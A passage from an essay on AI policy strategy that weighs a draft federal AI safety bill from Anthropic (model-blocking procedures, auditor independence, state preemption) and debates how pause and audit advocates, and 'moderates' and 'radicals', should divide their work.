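Bullock compared the draft with existing law, under which the government has already removed a model without any such procedure. The June export-control order on Anthropic's Fable 5 model formally barred access only for foreign nationals, but he writes that in practice it meant withdrawing the model from everyone. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft would also prevent any agency or official other than Commerce from suspending a model, and would bar states from acting on grounds of catastrophic risk.

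A court can act only on dangers that somebody has found. Developers would choose and pay their evaluators, and an evaluator could certify itself. Bullock expected evaluators to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point." He had made a similar complaint about the Illinois law, which requires only "demonstrated competence" and accepted auditing standards. The June text dealt with the problem by letting a federal agency license auditors, revoke their licenses and write rules on conflicts of interest.

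The case for involving a court is stronger than some critics allowed. A government that can block any model at will can also punish a company it dislikes, and Hashim thought the draft was the work of a company that a capricious administration had already targeted. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also took the danger of abuse seriously, but in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) he wanted the government to be able to take a model down first and the developer to be able to challenge the order quickly in court afterward. Both procedures let a judge correct a mistake, but they differ in whether the model stays available while the judge decides.

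### Could it forestall a stronger law?

The draft would override state laws on safety disclosure, incident reporting and evaluation. Only a new act of Congress, not Commerce, could tighten the federal rules that replaced them. Hashim found this indefensible because Anthropic itself expects AI to change so quickly. Jack Clark, one of its founders, had recently said that AI might improve itself without human help within a year. Hashim also thought that stronger state laws were imminent and that the draft could close off an unusually good chance to pass stronger federal ones.

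Bullock had made a similar argument about the Great American AI Act in July, even though he considered its safety rules the best yet proposed at the federal level. He judged the bill "net-negative" because for three years it would override any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. States had found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws, and he expected them to pass stronger ones in 2027, 2028 and 2029 as the dangers became harder to deny. Giving up those laws could leave the country with the rules of 2026 indefinitely.

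Supporters hoped that the phrase would cover only the three state safety laws, but he also showed that it might cover more. Courts have often judged a state law by what it does in practice rather than by what it claims to regulate. When California banned the sale of meat from pigs that were unable to walk before slaughter, the Supreme Court ruled that the ban in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operated, which federal law already governed. By the same reasoning, a state law on chatbots for children might count as regulating development if companies could comply only by training their models differently. Bullock thought that exchanging the three state laws for equivalent federal ones would have been "a very reasonable compromise."

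### Anthropic's replies

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied within days. He explained that congressional offices had wanted to see the company's proposals in the form of a bill, and that the draft left out ideas too new to turn into legal language. Mowshowitz quotes his reply to the main criticisms:

- On preemption, Cimino said it should be narrow and that Anthropic would revise the text. States would keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating whether a developer can shut down its models.
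- On blocking models, he compared the court procedure to existing ones for urgent workplace and chemical dangers. He agreed that the bar must not be so high that the government never uses the power, and said the draft left export controls and other national security powers in place.
- On the size of the danger required, he said Anthropic had copied the threshold from California law, but that it was probably time to reconsider it.

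If Cimino is right about export controls, the federal government could still repeat what it did in June, and Calvin's objection applies mainly to states and their courts. Mowshowitz was not persuaded by the comparison with workplaces, because a factory accident does not risk a permanent loss of human control. He also thought a company's opening offer shows what it would accept.

Amodei has asked for stricter rules than the draft contains. In June he wanted regulation modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which requires a manufacturer to show that an aircraft is safe before it carries passengers. The draft instead makes the government show that a model is dangerous. Anthropic last edited the draft on September 29, less than three weeks after Amodei had called for slower progress. In his November essay, which Mowshowitz quotes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026),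 Amodei wrote that a federal bill "should primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling." He thought states should be free to go further in most areas, and that obeying an AI law should not protect a company from lawsuits.

Anthropic's CEO gave his fullest explanation on December 7, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). He said that some congressional offices had asked for legislative language, and that his team had gone too far by turning concepts into a complete document with overly broad preemption. He had not read the text himself. He maintained that Anthropic's position had not changed, and promised to lobby in person on state and federal AI policy over the coming months.

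His account may well be accurate, but lawmakers still have reason to worry. An aide who received the draft couldn't have known that Anthropic's chief executive hadn't read it, and might have copied its preemption clause into a real bill. Advocates who want to know what a company supports should ask for its proposed text and give its essays less weight. If Anthropic shares the revised draft, it will be a better test of Amodei's position than the original draft or the essays.

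### Pricing preemption and rigidity

The calculation from the start of the section can include preemption. Suppose a federal law's own rules are worth 10, and that without it, states have a 40% chance of passing laws worth 30. Those state laws have an expected value of 12, so a federal law that blocks them has a net value of −2. A milder federal law whose rules are worth only 6 but which doesn't block state laws is better. The first law's rules would have to be worth 18 to match it.

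The answer depends heavily on what the states would do. If they had only a 10% chance of passing the stronger laws, the loss from broad preemption would be 3, and the first law would be worth 7, putting it slightly ahead. Someone who expects state legislatures to lose interest in AI can therefore reasonably accept a trade that Bullock would refuse.

Rigidity is harder to evaluate, because a regulator that can tighten rules can usually loosen them too. Bullock conceded that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had generally seemed skeptical of AI safety concerns, but still thought it worth giving the Commerce Department legal powers that it might use later if new evidence changed minds in the administration. A law could reduce the danger of loosening by setting minimum requirements that the regulator could only add to.

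Refusing all preemption can also make federal regulation harder to pass. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reviewed earlier preemption laws and found that Congress is most likely to regulate when an industry fears a growing number of state rules more than any single federal one. The best time for a deal seems to be after conflicting state laws have begun to multiply but before they are deeply entrenched, which fairly describes AI in late 2026. Preemption is then the most valuable thing supporters of regulation can offer, and they should be careful how much of it they concede. Cimino noted that some members of Congress are reluctant to pass any bill that does not limit regulation somewhere.

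A single stringency score captures none of this. A bill with frequent audits and a low threshold can score well and still leave the public with less protection in 2028 than if Congress had done nothing. In the agenda-setter model, a law that blocks the states also changes the policy that stays in place if a later bill fails. An advocate with an hour to read a bill should probably start with the clauses on what states may no longer do and who can change the rules without another vote in Congress.

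### Who should ask for what

An advocate may conclude that a pause campaign and an audit campaign are both worth running, but that doesn't mean the same group should run both.

A lawmaker considering an audit law may ask whether voting for it will satisfy the people calling her office. PauseAI can't truthfully say yes, but a group that wants only audits can. If lawmakers pass mild laws to relieve pressure, some group has to be able to offer them that relief. The experiments on radical flanks also suggest that voters think better of moderates they can tell apart from radicals.

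This arrangement is honest only if the moderate group means what it says. Staff who privately want a pause should not promise that audits will be enough. They can still say that an audit law is worth having even if no further regulation follows, and promise to publicly defend the lawmaker for supporting it.

One group can also make both demands if it is open about which it prefers and why the milder one is useful. The Future of Life Institute has done this by campaigning for a ban on superintelligence while signing the September letter that asked the Senate for audits. The demands fit together well when the milder rule would help enforce the stricter one, as audits would. They fit less well when the milder rule would preempt stricter state laws, and a pause group would have trouble explaining why it endorsed such a bill.

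Separate groups may each count only the effect on their own bill. Suppose a pause campaign raises the pause's chance of passing by 1 percentage point and lowers the audit law's by 3. Using the values from the first example, the net gain is 0.7. The audit group, counting only the loss to its own bill, may attack the campaign even if all its members would assign the two proposals the same values. The groups could avoid this by comparing estimates and agreeing on who does what. But closer coordination makes it easier for opponents to present them as one movement, which is the danger Leicht sees in shared funders.

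### Does moderate work improve judgment?

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on safety measures for AI companies, gives a different reason for some people to work as moderates. In *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*, he calls people who seek burdensome restrictions on AI "radicals" and people who seek safety measures that AI companies could easily adopt "moderates." He works as a moderate himself, partly because he is good at detailed technical argument, but he is excited about many radical projects and can imagine working on one.

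He says he spends much of his time trying to persuade staff at AI companies, who know the subject well and will notice if he bluffs. If they find a weak point in his argument, he has to repair it or change his mind. He also makes specific requests and can see whether people carry them out. Radicals, he says, mostly address politicians and the public, who know less and whose attention is hard to get. He thinks this rewards confidence and slogans and leaves radicals freer to be careless about details.

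Shlegeris agrees that moderates can become too friendly to the companies, and thinks that working inside one poses substantial risks to a person's judgment. He says the advantage is not a strong reason to think moderates have the right strategy. He also admits that he has mostly equated being a moderate with working with company staff, though he thinks people who seek small changes in government get many of the same benefits.

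Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that moderates had often been badly wrong. His examples were two reports from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, one that put the median date for human-level AI around 2050 and another that estimated the risk of catastrophe at 5%. In his view, people in such circles adopt beliefs that sound reasonable to each other, while "Reality is off doing something else." He got a detail of the second report wrong and accepted a correction, but his main complaint did not depend on that detail.

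One reader replied that Yudkowsky was criticizing moderate beliefs, whereas Shlegeris was defending moderate strategies. Someone can think that AI will probably kill everyone and still work on persuading a company to add one safeguard. Another pointed out that mistakes by some moderates or some radicals don't settle whether Shlegeris is right. A third defended Yudkowsky on the grounds that he had traced the moderates' errors to a common cause, the wish to seem moderate. If Yudkowsky is right about the cause, a well-informed audience gives less protection than Shlegeris thinks, because the audience may share that wish.

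Anthropic's draft offers some support to both views. People in the moderate policy groups understood the text well enough to find its worst clauses over a weekend, and the company promised changes within days. That is the kind of detailed knowledge Shlegeris has in mind. But many of the same people had worked alongside Anthropic on state laws, and despite that regular contact, they learned only from a leak what it was asking Congress for.

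Pause advocates could get some of the benefits Shlegeris describes, without giving up their demand, by regularly testing their arguments on knowledgeable people who disagree with them. Moderates could do the same with their radical critics. In the debate over Yudkowsky's objection, one reader proposed giving people credit for specific, gradable predictions made in advance and ignoring later claims that the answer had been obvious. Advocates on both sides could likewise write down, before a campaign begins, how far they expect it to move each bill.
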